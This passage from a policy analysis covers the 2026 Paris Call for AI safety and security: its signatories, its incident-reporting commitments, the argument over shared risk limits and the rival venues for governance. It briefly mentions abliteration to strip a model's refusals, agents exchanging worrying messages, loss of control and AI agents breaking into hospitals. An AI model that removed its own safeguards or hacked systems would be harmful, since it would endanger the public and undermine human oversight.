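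In a separate passage on open models, developers "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models, and they promise no specific precautions. Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

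#### Incident sharing

The third commitment is to share information and build early warning systems. It covers serious cyber incidents, cases in which developers lose control of AI, and "precursor signals" of serious harm. The messages that OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging in late May would probably count as precursor signals.

The Paris Call's signatories first say they are "committed" to reporting, but the wording then weakens. They only "recognize the value" of sharing information in good time, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do not define "serious" or set a deadline, so OpenAI could still argue that it told Australia about the Medicare breach in good time.

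Governments promised to offer secure and confidential channels to employees and others who report systemic risks on reasonable grounds, which is the only promise here that anyone can check.

### Who signed

Sources differ on the number of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's page of 10 November lists nine countries and nine companies.

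| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Research and civil society groups | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

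The three extra countries probably joined after Canada drew up its list, because Canada described the declaration as open and the list as still being updated. The Dutch list is later, so nine countries is the better figure for 10 November, though others may have joined since. Neither government explains why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from the Dutch list. The Canadian version of the text gives the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

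Only five of the first 20 countries to back the Call for Control are on the Dutch list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Singapore and the European Commission are not on it, and neither is Australia, which had the most recent reason to want faster warnings from AI companies.

### The argument over shared risk limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Paris Call as weak because it sets no shared risk limits. A shared limit could, for example, bar companies from releasing a model that can on its own break into well-defended hospitals until independent testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. Under the Paris Call, each company decides how much risk to accept. OpenAI did so in September, when it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level for hacking capability and released the model two days later.

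The signatories argue that cooperation has to start with things people can do now. In the declaration, they stress the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" and a predictable set of rules. Macron said he had obtained commitments from everyone on better independent evaluation, faster sharing of alerts and greater responsibility for developers. A sensible technical argument for this order is that a common limit means little while testers measure hacking ability in different ways. Governments could agree on the tests first and set the limit later.

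That argument would be stronger if the declaration had a date for finishing the tests. Ministers in Seoul promised shared thresholds in 2024 and never produced them, and the Paris Call makes it easy to repeat that failure, so CeSIA is right about the main weakness. Even so, the commitment to shutdown mechanisms during internal use is a useful addition to earlier promises, and it can take effect without an agreed limit.

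Within days, on 12 November, the British and Norwegian AI ministers agreed to explore closer work between their testing bodies, including on cybersecurity, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That statement is not binding either, and the work depends on available resources. But sharing test methods between two institutes is easier than getting everyone to agree on a format, and the larger group could copy the two institutes' approach.

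### What the missing signatures mean

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

Three large American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed although the US government did not. They can disclose risks and install shutdown mechanisms regardless of the government's position. Their promise to support independent evaluators is less certain, because the Trump administration had already temporarily blocked foreign testers from the newest models. The US government has also made no commitment to publish its own test results or pass on warnings. Its hacking test is secret, and the incident channel it is building with China would serve only those two governments.

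China's absence matters most for open models, because Chinese developers publish many of the best ones and none of those developers signed the Paris Call. If someone removed the safeguards from a Chinese model and used it to attack a hospital in Oslo, Norway would have no channel to the developer through the Paris Call, and nobody could switch off the attacker's copy.

Google and Meta must follow the EU's AI Act in Europe whether or not they sign a declaration, and both made the Seoul commitments. Britain's AI Security Institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Their absence from the Paris Call therefore matters less where a government has legal powers over the company or a working relationship with it than it does elsewhere. For example, Google made no promise under the Paris Call to warn Ottawa if one of its agents broke into a Canadian hospital, while OpenAI made at least a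 vague one.

### A UN framework within a year

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. In September he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality.

Independent oversight would fill the largest gap in the Paris Call, in which companies and governments largely judge themselves. The idea also resembles the institution that the Call for Control proposes. But a Secretary-General can only propose a framework, which the member states then have to agree on. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so persuading them will fall mostly to his successor.

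A year is very little time to agree on an international framework. The OECD, which has far fewer members than the UN, needed about that long to write non-binding principles, and the Council of Europe spent two years negotiating its AI treaty. UN members could pass a General Assembly resolution by November 2027 even if the United States voted against it, but the resolution would not be binding. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined. A framework that left out the United States would do little to constrain the companies that caused the incidents of 2026.

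### Britain's G20 presidency and the Geneva summit

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20's members include the United States, China, India, Russia, the EU and the African Union. As chair, Britain can put security on the agenda, as it did at Bletchley Park, but it cannot choose who attends. The G20 works by consensus, so a single member's objection can keep a sentence out of the final text. Britain would have a better chance of getting agreement on common test methods than on a new regulator, because the United States already takes part in the network of testing institutes.

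The next AI summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, a conference panel description, expresses the hope that "summit declarations finally become durable governance frameworks" there. The Swiss organisers have so far announced more modest priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use. These could include security but do not guarantee a session on it.

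The Geneva summit will take place a little over seven months after the Paris Call, long enough to see whether the signatories have kept their promises. Without any new agreement, the organisers could ask how many evaluations the signatories have published, whether the shared collection exists, and how quickly companies reported incidents. But these questions would embarrass some participants, which hosts usually try to avoid.

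### Comparing the four venues

Officials who want rules on AI hacking can now take them to the UN, the Paris Call group, the G20 or the AI summits.

| Venue | Members | Authority | Speed | Part played by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 193 states, 15 of them on the Security Council | The Council can bind all members, subject to five vetoes; Assembly resolutions on AI would not bind them | Guterres wants a framework by November 2027 | Speak when invited |
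| Paris Call | Nine countries on 10 November 2026, without the United States or China | None beyond the signatories' own laws | Leaders agreed the text at one meeting | Sign alongside governments |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Agreements are political and need consensus | British presidency lasts through 2027 | Advise through a separate business group |
| Geneva summit | The hosts choose; 90 countries endorsed the last declaration | Declarations are voluntary | June 2027, 16 months after New Delhi | Attend, and make their own pledges |

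Of these venues, only the UN could make decisions that bind every country, and the United States has said it does not want that. The Paris Call moved fastest because countries that objected could stay out, but this also left it without the two governments it most needed. The G20 includes both, but its members probably cannot agree on anything stronger than shared methods.

Incident reporting does not have to wait for the slower venues. Bengio and the three company heads all asked for it, and the Paris signatories have already promised it in principle. Before the Geneva meeting, the nine governments could agree on emergency contacts and a reporting deadline with the companies that signed. Limits on models are different, because a limit that American and Chinese developers can ignore would mainly restrict companies such as Mistral and Cohere, which are behind them.
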